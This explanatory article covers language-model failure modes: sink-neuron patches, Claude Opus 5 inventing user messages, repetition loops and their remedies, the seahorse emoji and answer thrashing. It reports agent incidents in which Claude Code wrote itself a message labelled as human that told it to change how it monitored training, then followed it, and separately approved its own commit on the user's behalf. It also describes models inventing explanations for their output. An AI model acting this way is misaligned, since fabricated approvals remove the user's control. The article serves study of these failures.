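Yona and colleagues designed a patch that acts on a single sink neuron. It records the neuron's output for the second token, which shows how the neuron responds to a token that is not the first, and uses that value for every later token. The first token keeps its sink, but repetition cannot create another. They report that the patch prevented divergence in two examples from the first LLaMA. Without it, the model had drifted from "poem" into an account of the United States in the 19th century, and from "company" into advertising copy.

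To check for side effects, the researchers ran three models on five standard tests with and without the patch. The table shows the change in scores in percentage points.

| Test | LLaMA 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
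| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible. That seems fair for the two Llama models, apart from one drop of 1.83 points. But Mistral did worse on all five tests, by 0.68 points on average, so the patch may slightly reduce its performance. Yona and colleagues do not report how often the patch prevents divergence over a large set of prompts.

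The explanation also has gaps. Some words, such as "dust", never created sinks in Llama 2, no matter how often they occurred. All four models had sink neurons, but the way Llama 2's first layer identifies the first token was unique to that model. The convergence affects any transformer whose tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, and the patch blocks only one of its consequences.

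Above all, it is still unclear why a model that stops repeating should recite memorised text, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. Their example of a leak comes from Pythia-12b, an open model that responded to 50 copies of "as" with a description of 3D printing. The description paraphrases a web page in the training data, so it would not have counted as memorised under the 50-token rule.

### Claude Opus 5 and the text that wasn't there

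In late July 2026, users found that when a message referred to text that was supposed to follow but ended without it, Claude Opus 5 sometimes wrote the missing text itself. It typically wrote a request in the voice of a user, and sometimes a whole conversation between a user and an assistant. Often, though, it gave the sensible response and said that no text had arrived.

Most of the evidence comes from forums and blogs, where people tend to post their most striking results. In the forum thread *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, one user shared a 28-turn conversation that Claude had invented about a painful family matter. It ended with the imaginary user going to bed. When asked why it had written such text, Claude consistently said that it came from the user's prompt.

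*What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) collects several hundred of these outputs. The first attempt produced a normal reply. The second used the same message and produced an accurate short biography of Nicholls's late father. Later outputs included a rejection letter for a study Nicholls had never carried out, short stories, poems and unintelligible text. Nicholls studies how chatbots reinforce delusions. Claude's memory feature was switched on, which gave the model notes from earlier conversations. Many outputs rearranged these notes into fiction, and several portrayed Nicholls as delusional.

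Some users feared that they were reading other people's private messages. Nicholls considers this very unlikely. The supposed user messages were full of expressions that Claude often uses, such as "load-bearing", and the personal details in them came from Nicholls's life. Claude could also have written them without copying a real message, because it was trained on many examples of how users write.

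Not everyone could reproduce the effect. One participant in the thread got it about 70% of the time after correcting a detail of punctuation. Another tried more than 30 times on the claude.ai website without success, then managed it through Anthropic's interface for programmers. A third compared accounts of the same type and concluded that some never showed the effect, perhaps because Anthropic's servers handled their requests differently. Several people also saw it in the previous model, Opus 4.8.

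### Confusion about whose turn it is

Users usually explain this as the model losing track of whose turn it is. The software has marked the user's message as finished, but the message reads as if more were coming, so the model continues it instead of replying. Research on other models makes this plausible. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that when a text's style and its markers point to different speakers, a model's hidden states mostly represent the speaker suggested by the style. They call this role confusion.

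The best measurements of the Opus 5 case come from *I sent Claude Opus 5* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things. The post covers a closely related trigger, a message that contains only a formatting mark. The blogger had Claude run the tests and draft the analysis, and a model from OpenAI checked the statistics. The tests included 649 requests sent through Amazon's cloud service and 720 sent directly to Anthropic. Claude often responded with a complete document, such as a short story or the log of a deep-sea research station. Ten identical requests produced replies ranging from 17 to 4,867 tokens, and every reply ended normally, with the end token.

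One test checked whether Claude was continuing the user's text or whether a hidden template from the chat software was leaking into the reply. The message was the start of a document header and stopped after the word "post". Claude's reply began in the middle of a word, turning "post" into longer labels such as "post_id". A leaked template could not have fitted the user's last word like this. Claude continued unfinished text only when the formatting suggested a document. When an ordinary sentence broke off in the middle of a word, Claude pointed out in all 12 trials that the message seemed to be cut off.

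The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the conversation. Claude wrote documents in 7 to 10 out of 12 replies without a system prompt. The instruction "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference (9 out of 12) unless Claude was also allowed to reason before replying (1 out of 12). When the system prompt said that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it wrote no documents in 24 trials and asked for clarification every time. The groups are small, but a difference between 9 out of 12 and 0 out of 24 is unlikely to be due to chance. This result supports the users' explanation, because the system prompt that worked supplied the information missing from the message.

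Ordinary chatbots can give the strange replies when a message refers to missing text, as Nicholls and several forum users found on claude.ai. The blogger concluded that ordinary chatbots are safe because nearly all of them have such a system prompt, and this may still be true for bare formatting marks.

Claude behaved only partly like a base model, although users often said it was acting as one. It continued the text, but in its own characteristic style, and when it appeared as itself in the invented conversations, it never gave in to the imaginary user's demands for harmful help, according to Nicholls. ChatGPT's divergence in 2023 was closer to how a base model behaves, because ChatGPT reproduced text from its base training word for word.

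In two of the blog's tests, the confusion went further. In one, Claude made up a message from someone learning to bake mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother, stopped mid-sentence, and began reasoning about why the user's message was incomplete. It then gave the imaginary user sound advice about the dough.

Such a mistake is more serious when the model can act. In a forum post, Young describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was monitoring the training of other models on its own when it wrote itself a message labelled as coming from a human. The message contained an instruction to change how it monitored the training, which it followed. Young saw this with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Another user reports that Claude Code asked whether it should save some changes and then answered "Yes, please commit" on the user's behalf. The user stopped it in time. A commenter suspected that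 the markers between turns had failed, but nobody in the thread could show how. Programmers can reduce the risk by having the software accept approvals only from the user's actual input.

Anthropic had not commented publicly on the Opus 5 case when Nicholls wrote about it. One forum user found that the trick had stopped working on claude.ai, and Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August, although it still worked better in Opus 4.8. This suggests that Anthropic changed something, but it is unclear whether the company retrained the model, altered the system prompt or blocked the known messages. Anthropic has since reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, is less likely than its predecessors to "hallucinate inputs", which could include inventing user messages.

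## Why generated text gets stuck in a loop

Language models also repeat themselves without being asked to. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google. When asked for an alphabetical list of the 88 constellations, the model gave 47 mostly correct entries and then wrote "Volans" 41 times. In other cases, a model repeats one sentence until it reaches the token limit.

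### Each copy makes the next more likely

A language model predicts text partly from patterns in the text so far, and repetition is a very simple pattern. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) describes a test with the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." As the prompt repeated the sentence, the probability the model gave its words quickly rose to almost 1. Researchers call this self-reinforcement, and it also occurs in models that converse by voice. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it in the next 20 seconds.

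A little algebra shows how long a loop will last. Suppose that after each copy of a sentence, the model writes another complete copy with probability *p*. The probability of at least one more copy is *p*, that of at least two more is *p*², and so on. The expected number of further copies is the sum of these probabilities:

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p*/(1 − *p*)

This gives 9 further copies if *p* is 0.9, 99 if it is 0.99, and 999 if it is 0.999. When *p* is close to 1, a tiny increase can make the loop ten times longer.

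The probability of a whole copy, *p*, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is lower than any of them. If a sentence has 20 tokens and each continues the loop with a probability of 0.99, *p* is only about 0.82, and the expected number of further copies is between 4 and 5. The expected number rises to about 50 if the probability per token is 0.999, and to about 500 if it is 0.9999.

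Because of self-reinforcement, the probability *p* that the model produces another copy rises with each copy. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) calculates the probability that a loop survives a given number of further copies by multiplying the values of *p* for those copies. If the chance of escape is 1/4 at the first opportunity, then 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on, the product never falls below 1/2. The loop then has an even chance of running forever, although the model could leave it at any point. If the chance of escape shrinks more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the loop is certain to end eventually.

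Many programs that run language models make it harder to escape a loop by limiting the choice of tokens. With top-p sampling, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. This prevents absurd choices, but if the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only candidate left. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short texts up to 200 times in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. With a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts left the model unable to choose any other token during the last ten repetitions, whereas without the threshold it always could. A low temperature makes escape even harder. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p, a token with an original probability of just 0.823 can become the only candidate.

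### Why greedy decoding must stop or cycle

With greedy decoding, a model must eventually loop unless it stops. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and each prediction depends only on the last *W* tokens, there are *V*^*W* possible windows, and the model always continues the same window in the same way. After at most *V*^*W* steps, it must either have selected the end token or have reached a window that occurred before. In the second case, it will write the same continuation, return to the same window, and repeat this forever.

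The argument depends on exact arithmetic and a context window that moves along with the text. Many services instead end the reply when the window is full, so the same input never recurs.

Even where the argument applies, the bound is far too large to explain real loops. Gemma's list of constellations, for example, went wrong at entry 48. With Pythia-70m's vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, a window of just two tokens allows about 2.5 billion combinations. For a window of 1,000 tokens, the number of combinations has 4,702 digits. If the continuations were random, the first repeated window would typically appear after roughly the square root of that many steps, a number that still has more than 2,300 digits.

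Real models are far from random, as Vera Zúñiga (2026) shows in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. Zúñiga gave 17 models only the last two tokens as context and followed their greedy choices from 96 random starting pairs. In eight of the models, at least 30% of the starts ended in a single token repeating forever. For Pythia-70m the figure was 80%, and the repeated token was nearly always a line break. But with a window of 16 tokens, such endings disappeared in four of the six models tested. A model that uses its whole text as context must therefore get into loops in some other way.

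Vera Zúñiga's results are also relevant to an older dispute about whether repetition comes from the training text or from the network. GPT-Neo learned from the same collection of text as Pythia. Its two larger versions also reached the line break from more than half of the starts, but they hardly ever stayed there, so the training text alone doesn't determine the outcome. However, these were finished models that differ in many ways. A controlled experiment by Li and colleagues in 2023 gives stronger evidence about the cause. They trained GPT-2 on more and less repetitive text, and the more repetitive text led to more repetitive output.

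### One symptom, several mechanisms

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), by Ari Holtzman and colleagues, first drew wide attention to repetition. It showed that models such as GPT-2 wrote bland, repetitive text when the software looked for the most probable continuation. The paper proposed top-p sampling as a remedy, but the same method can lock a model into a loop that has already started. Later models looped less as they grew larger and their training data improved. Most research treated repetition as a single problem.

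Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found evidence of at least two mechanisms for these loops. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. About 82% of the continuations ended in a cycle. They then put each repeated passage into a new prompt twice in a row, without the text that had led to it. The model continued these prompts with the same cycles, so the researchers could compare how it produced identical output in two situations.

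After natural text, the model gave the repeated words a high probability from the start. When the prompt contained only the repeated passage, the probability began low and rose steeply around the second copy. Some of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because after natural text the model had itself chosen each word of the first copy as the most probable one. The attention heads give better evidence that the two cases differ. Two heads promoted repetition in both cases, but one of the most active heads after natural text worked against repetition when the prompt contained only the repeated passage. Many heads contributed a little after natural text, whereas with the repeated passage alone, a few heads accounted for most of the effect and others increasingly promoted a token that would break the cycle. Mahaut and Franzon inferred each head's contribution from its output and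 did not switch any heads off, so they have not proved that these heads cause the loops.

A loop may start for one reason and continue for another, with the model's general ability to copy patterns taking over once a natural text has repeated itself a couple of times. After natural text, top-p sampling often changed which passage the model repeated but did not stop the repetition. When the prompt contained several copies of a passage, the model usually kept repeating that same passage even with top-p sampling.

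Diffusion language models can also get stuck in loops, even though they refine a whole text over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. Some of them use their estimate from one round as an input to the next. According to *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026), this feedback can cause repetition, and a model trained without it produced almost none.

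### Reasoning models that go round in circles

Looping became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which often go back to check a step or start over. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

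All the models looped at low temperatures and looped less at higher ones. Within the same family, smaller models looped more. At temperature 0, the looping rate was 76% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 49% for one with 7 billion and 37% for one with 32 billion. Many small reasoning models are distilled, meaning they learn by imitating the responses of a larger model, the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. The smaller model cannot have picked up all that looping from its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that it learned the teacher's behaviour imperfectly.

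Harder problems caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest. The exception was Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which often solved an easy problem and then kept writing that it would now give the answer. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also reports that a substantial share of failed attempts at the 2025 problems contained loops, and that larger models produced fewer of them.

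Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which imperfect learning leads to loops. In one of them, the student can't distinguish the correct next step from other plausible ones. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to restate something 30% of the time. If five next steps look plausible to the student, it matches the teacher best by splitting the 70% evenly, which gives each step 14%. Going back keeps its 30%, so it becomes the student's most probable choice. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable choice, so the teacher would always move forward, while the student would go back each time and face the same decision again.

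To test this, the researchers trained a small transformer to find its way through a simple network with five branches, using examples that had these probabilities. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, while choosing a branch at random would succeed in 20%. It spent most of its time moving between the starting point and the fork. When the branches were shorter, which made the correct one easier to learn, it hardly looped at all.

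The other mechanism requires only small errors. In a second version of the task, the five branches were equally likely in the examples. The transformer learned these probabilities almost correctly, but it gave some branches slightly more than 20% and tended to favour the same ones each time it returned to the fork. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a fixed choice, so the model kept trying branches that had already failed. Its accuracy was 44%, compared with about 99% when it chose with some randomness. Self-reinforcement can't fully explain the repeated preference, because the second most probable branch also tended to stay the same, even though greedy decoding never chose it.

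Self-reinforcement can make either kind of loop harder to leave. When the researchers made one in a thousand training examples an endless loop, the model behaved normally at first, but once it had gone back several times, the probability of going back again rose towards 1. The text that language models learn from also contains a few such repetitions.

These experiments explain how loops can arise, but the network task is much simpler than mathematics. The evidence from real models is mainly examples. In one, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to calculate a probability about pairs of letters and got stuck restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. The researchers let this student model and its teacher each continue five times from a point just before the final loop. The student looped every time and the teacher never did, which fits the idea that the student could not find the next step.

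### LoopBench

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a test called LoopBench specifically to provoke loops. It has 700 tasks of seven types. Three types require long calculations, such as a division to hundreds of decimal places. The others require the model to keep track of many dependent steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. One puzzle resembles Bae's circular statements. Thirty people stand in a circle, and each says that exactly two of the next three are lying. (One solution is that all thirty are lying.)

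Duan and colleagues distinguish number loops, in which the model repeats a group of digits for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which it repeats whole sentences. Number loops occurred in all kinds of models, but statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. At medium randomness, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without special reasoning training, fell into statement loops in 0.6% of tasks. A reasoning model of the same size, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, did so in 36%.

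The table gives the share of replies with either type of loop for some of the reasoning models, next to Pipis and colleagues' results for the same models.

| Model | AIME, temperature 0 | LoopBench, temperature 0.1 | LoopBench, 0.6 | LoopBench, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 67% | 50% | 14% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 70% | 41% | 21% |
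| QwQ-32B | 4% | 46% | 30% | 20% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 53% | 41% | 48% |

In four of these models, looping fell steadily as randomness increased, but Phi-4-reasoning looped more at a randomness setting of 1.0 than at 0.6. Commercial models looped less often. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced, had rates of 5% to 7%.

The figures for number loops may be too high. One published example asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point and could be counted as a loop.

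Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and a model's size or whether it was distilled, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the larger ones looped less in both studies. Comparisons between families are less clear. At the medium setting, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B each looped in 27% to 31% of tasks, while a distilled version of Qwen3-8B looped in 15%. Size and distillation matter in some families, but they don't reliably predict how often a given model will loop.

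Statement loops usually start before the exact repetition does. The model first goes over the same ideas in different words, with many sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait". Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise this phase from the model's hidden states. It gives each sentence *i* a score *x*ᵢ, and the software keeps a running total:

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *r*)

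Here *r* is the average score in normal reasoning. A single suspicious sentence raises the total only briefly, but a long series makes it grow. The software raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row.

In eight models, this detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the repetition began. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal replies. The test used about as many looping replies as normal ones, but loops are much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies would loop. A detector that catches 74% of loops and has a false-alarm rate of 28% would correctly flag 37 replies and wrongly flag 266. It could therefore trigger a mild response, such as a second check, but should not end the reply.

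Duan and colleagues also tried to end loops by inserting an instruction to conclude and give the answer. With number loops, between 58% and 80% of the models' chains of reasoning then ended within 4,000 tokens. Intervening at the early warning worked better for statement loops in most models. The test measured only whether the model finished reasoning, not whether its answer was correct.

### Long lists in Gemma 4

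The Gemma 4 study shows that everyday requests can cause loops too. Lazaridis and colleagues asked four Gemma 4 models for eight lists, including the noble gases, the original 151 Pokémon and the episodes of *The Wire*. They ran each prompt eight times each with reasoning mode on and off, at a temperature of 0.7. The highest looping rate was 87.5% (7 of 8 replies), when E2B listed the constellations without reasoning, but across all prompts and models about 10% of replies looped.

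Some loops repeated a short phrase exactly until the reply reached its length limit. In others, like the list with 41 entries for Volans, the numbering continued correctly while the content stayed the same. A token cap doesn't prevent this second kind of loop, because the list can end normally at number 88 before reaching the cap.

When the two larger models had room for 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they sometimes failed in a third way, which Lazaridis and colleagues call doom looping. The model tries to correct itself over and over without repeating itself exactly. In one reply, the largest model used thousands of tokens on the title of one episode of *The Wire* and at one point wrote, "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly". Stating that it was looping did not help, probably because the model could not recall the title.

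### Randomness and repetition penalties

The easiest remedy is a higher temperature, which many developers recommend for their reasoning models. It gives the model more chances to leave a loop but does not correct what it learned badly. In one version of the network task, the transformer took 67 steps on average at a temperature of 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal in only 72% of cases. Very high temperatures also produce nonsensical choices. Randomness works well when the model's errors are small, as in the second version of the task.

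Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already occurred. A common version divides positive scores by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1.3, a score of 13 drops to 10, which makes the token about 20 times less probable relative to unused ones. But good text also repeats tokens, and *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) points out that such penalties cannot distinguish a harmless line break from the start of a loop. When Lazaridis and colleagues used a factor of 1.3 with Gemma 4 E4B, 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken code. The model replaced the command `writeln!`, which it had already used, with `writable!`, which doesn't exist. It also refused a request with the words "I cannot help with thus". A factor of 1.15 did not damage the code.

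A fixed penalty may also be too weak to break the loop. In Chen and Wang's calculation, top-p sampling leaves no alternative to the loop's next token once that token's probability reaches 0.9. Subtracting 3 points from the token's score raises this threshold to 0.9945, but self-reinforcement can push the probability even higher. A penalty guarantees an escape only if it keeps growing as the loop continues.

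The DRY sampler, whose name stands for "Don't Repeat Yourself", uses a growing penalty. It looks for an earlier passage that matches the most recent tokens and penalises the token that would extend the match. If the match is *M* tokens long, the default penalty is:

0.8 × 1.75^(*M* − 2)

A match of 4 tokens lowers the score of the token that would extend it by 2.45 points, and a match of 10 tokens lowers it by about 70. Short phrases can recur freely, but long copies soon become almost impossible. To protect formatting, DRY ends a match at any line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Chen and Wang found that if a loop contains such a character every few tokens, as in many lists and data files, the match stays short and the penalty stops growing. In their tests, 199 loops survived DRY, and none had more than seven tokens in a row without one of these characters.

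One proposal is to count how often the same continuation has occurred, regardless of formatting. If *c* earlier passages of at least 24 tokens match and continue with the same token, and *c* is at least 2, the penalty is 0.8 × 3^(*c* − 2). In 1,800 replies from five models, adding this rule to DRY reduced loops from 167 to 34, and none of the remaining loops ran to the length limit.

DRY also lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because mathematical reasoning often requires copying long expressions. When Chen and Wang used only their counting rule, accuracy stayed at its normal level and one reply in 1,800 ran to the limit, although the models wrote fewer new items in lists. The counting rule is therefore the most promising of the penalties, but Chen and Wang have tested it only on fairly small models. It also cannot stop a model from repeating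 an idea in new words.

### Changing the model

Better training could remove the cause of some loops. In the second version of the network task, Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples to favour branches not yet tried. The transformer then found the goal every time with greedy decoding and never returned to a branch. Nobody has shown that such a simple change works as well for a full-sized reasoning model.

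Lazaridis and colleagues instead looked for neurons that contribute to the loops. They recorded replies that looped, estimated how much each neuron in selected layers raised the probability of the repeated token, and then changed the neurons that seemed most responsible. In E2B, reversing the effect of a single neuron removed all 13 loops in 128 replies, but they had chosen that neuron using the same prompts. On 96 new replies, mostly to reworded versions of the prompts, loops fell only from 6 to 4. The edit prevented five loops but caused three new ones, and fewer replies ended normally.

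Larger edits worked better in some models. Their results on the new replies were:

| Model | Edit | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 of 96 | 2 of 96 |
| 26B | 3 groups of neurons (experts) | 9 of 96 | 6 of 96 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 of 96 | 3 of 96 |

To check whether the choice of neurons mattered, the researchers made random edits of the same size. All five random edits to E4B left more loops than the selected edit, but for the 26B model the selected edit did no better than random ones. In E2B, the two-neuron edit made some lists less complete. The ranking of neurons also changed greatly from one recorded loop to the next, so the study did not find a general "loop neuron" that developers could remove.

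For comparison, Lazaridis and colleagues tried Antidoom, a training method from the company Liquid AI. It takes pairs of possible next tokens at the point where a loop begins and trains the model to prefer the token that avoids the loop. Antidoom's own detector found repetition in 181 of 400 replies from the original Qwen3.5-4B, in 104 after an edit to 100 neurons, and in none after Antidoom training. Training for too long brought some loops back and seriously damaged the model's other abilities. With Gemma 4 E4B, for which the researchers had only about a tenth as many training pairs, the method made no difference overall.

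Even with Qwen, where the score was perfect, 113 of the 181 replies that had originally looped still ran to the token limit after the training. They no longer repeated themselves in a way that the detector recognised, but they did not reach an answer either.

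## When a model cannot write the answer it has computed

A model sometimes repeats an error that it has just pointed out itself. In the best-known example, ChatGPT insisted that there was a seahorse emoji, which does not exist. It would write a different animal emoji, take it back and try again. The example began with a conversation that a user of X, formerly Twitter, posted on 6 September 2025, according to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a test that grew out of the post. Heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* quotes one reply, "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all," and reports that Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly.

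Many people also remember a seahorse emoji. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) explains that Unicode, the international standard for text characters, has never included one, and that a proposal to add it failed in 2018. A Japanese word processor from 1988 did have one, in place of the zodiac dragon, but that can't be the one most people remember. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible explanations for the same mistake in language models. The models may have learned it from people's false memories in the training text, or they may generalise from the many other sea animals in Unicode.

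Either reason would explain why a model answers "yes". Neither explains why it then writes a fish and contradicts itself.

### What the logit lens shows

Theia Vogel, who posts as voooooogel, looked for the cause inside a model. Vogel first published the analysis as a reply on Twitter and then expanded it into an article, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* It uses the logit lens, a method from the blog post *interpreting GPT*. A logit is a token's score, which the model normally computes only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same output step to the hidden state *h* after an earlier layer *l*, where *w*ᵢ is again the output row of token *i*:

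score of token *i* at layer *l* = *w*ᵢ · *h*ₗ

The tokens with the highest scores show roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. A researcher can compare layers to see how the prediction develops.

Vogel found that a model asked about the seahorse emoji builds a hidden state that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". This approach works for a horse, because a hidden state that combines "horse" with "emoji" matches a row in the output table, and the model writes the horse emoji. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces Brian Huang's explanation that, to write "hello", a model needs a hidden state similar to the output row for "hello". The model builds the corresponding state for the seahorse emoji, but the output table has no matching row.

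A made-up example shows what happens next. Suppose that a hidden state has only three numbers, which stand for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and that the model produces (1, 1, 2). Suppose also that only three tokens come close:

| Possible next token | Output row | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 42% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 42% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 16% |

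If a seahorse emoji existed and had the row (1, 1, 1), it would score 4 and have a probability of 53%. Without it, the software divides all the probability among the other tokens. This step uses only the differences between scores, so the probabilities would be the same if every score were 10 points lower. They therefore can't show that even the best match is poor.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers. Many tokenizers also split an emoji into several tokens. The usual encoding uses four bytes each for the tropical fish and the horse's head, and the first three are identical. A model that writes emojis byte by byte may therefore be committed to an animal emoji before it reaches the byte that determines which animal.

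*interpreting GPT* itself warns that the hidden states probably contain information that the logit lens does not reveal. Bau Lab adds that earlier layers may represent information in a form that the output step was not trained to read. A later version, the tuned lens, corrects for this and gives more meaningful results in the early layers. Outsiders cannot apply these methods to ChatGPT or Claude, so for those models Vogel's explanation is an inference from how an open model works.

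### Why the corrections fail

Once the model has written a fish, the fish is part of the input for the next forward pass. The model can read it, and a text that introduces a seahorse and then shows a fish is likely to continue with a correction. But the correction doesn't remove the assumption that the emoji exists. As long as the text still implies this, the model builds the same combination of "seahorse" and "emoji", and the output table still has no entry for it. The model can end the loop by writing that there is no such emoji, but its own earlier "yes" makes that less likely. Each failed attempt also adds to a pattern that the model may continue, as with other repetition loops.

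Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* reports a rival theory from a user named van der Meulen. He suggested that the model splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse", and that "sea" leads it to the tropical fish emoji. This can't be the whole explanation, because models handle many multi-token words. His explanation of the next step is more consistent with Vogel's. In his account, statements followed by corrections are common in the training text, so a correction becomes the most probable continuation after the wrong emoji.

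Futurism instead saw the replies as a sign of ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That tendency could contribute to the first "yes", but it does not explain why the model then retracts it.

The corrections often sound as if the model knew what it had meant to write. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) gives a reason not to take such statements literally. Its software secretly replaces every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word and lets the model continue. When "rowboat" appeared in an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!" and apologised for its mistake. Qwen2.5-14B found "doormat" in its answer about the alphabet and blamed a typo in the user's question. Neither model had made an error, so both had invented explanations that fit the text. A chatbot's statement that it meant to show a seahorse may be true,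 but its hidden states are better evidence of that.

A model has little chance to learn about this gap in base training, because it learns to predict text that people wrote and gets no feedback on what its own output step does with "seahorse plus emoji". Later training on the model's own replies can provide that feedback if wrong emojis earn a lower score.

### How newer models answer

Opper's AI Roundtable, which puts the same question to several models, shows that the wording still mattered in 2026. In *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro all answered no. Kimi K2.5 first answered that Unicode had approved the emoji in 2018, but changed its answer after receiving the others' replies.

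The models did worse when the question assumed that a seahorse emoji existed. In Opper's *can you type the seahorse emoji*, five of six models said they could, and several offered horses or squids. The sixth, Claude Opus 4.6, said there was nothing to type. In Opper's *what color is the seahorse emoji?*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 pointed out the false assumption. Gemini 3.5 Flash said the emoji was orange and had been approved in 2021. Grok 4.3 said it was blue, but also said a seahorse was "not standard".

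These are single replies from different sets of models, so they can't show how often each model fails. Some of the answers may also be correct because the question is famous. Heise noted that Gemini and Meta AI already had information about the article on the phenomenon, and Claude Fable 5 called the seahorse a well-known case of false memory. A model can learn that the seahorse emoji doesn't exist and still have trouble with other emojis that people wrongly assume exist. A fairer test would use nonexistent emojis that nobody has written about.

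The errors have also changed. ChatGPT's output in 2025 degenerated into a long series of corrections, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 gave fluent, complete replies that were wrong.

### A model that computes 24 and writes 48

In February 2026, Anthropic described a similar failure in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report it published with the model. During training, the model sometimes went back and forth between two answers to a problem. Anthropic calls this answer thrashing and had already seen it in Claude Opus 4.5.

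In the published example, the model has to find the area *S* of a triangle and arrives at −½*S* = −12, which gives *S* = 24. The model works this out correctly several times, but writes 48 whenever it states the result. It writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident", and then does it again. Later it writes in capitals that it has just typed 48 again, suggests that a demon has possessed it, and says it will give 48 because its fingers are possessed. At the end it derives 24 once more, but gives 48 as its final answer.

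Anthropic often found this behaviour when the stored answer used to grade the model's replies was wrong. For the triangle problem, the training software had given a higher reward for the answer 48.

A simplified calculation shows how such a label can override correct reasoning. Suppose the model attempts the problem ten times, and nine replies end with 24 and one with 48. The software gives the reply with 48 a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average reward is 0.1. A common training rule makes each reply more or less probable in proportion to the difference between its reward and the average. That difference is +0.9 for the wrong answer and −0.1 for each right one. After enough rounds, the model will tend to write 48 for this problem, while training on thousands of correctly labelled problems still rewards it for calculating properly.

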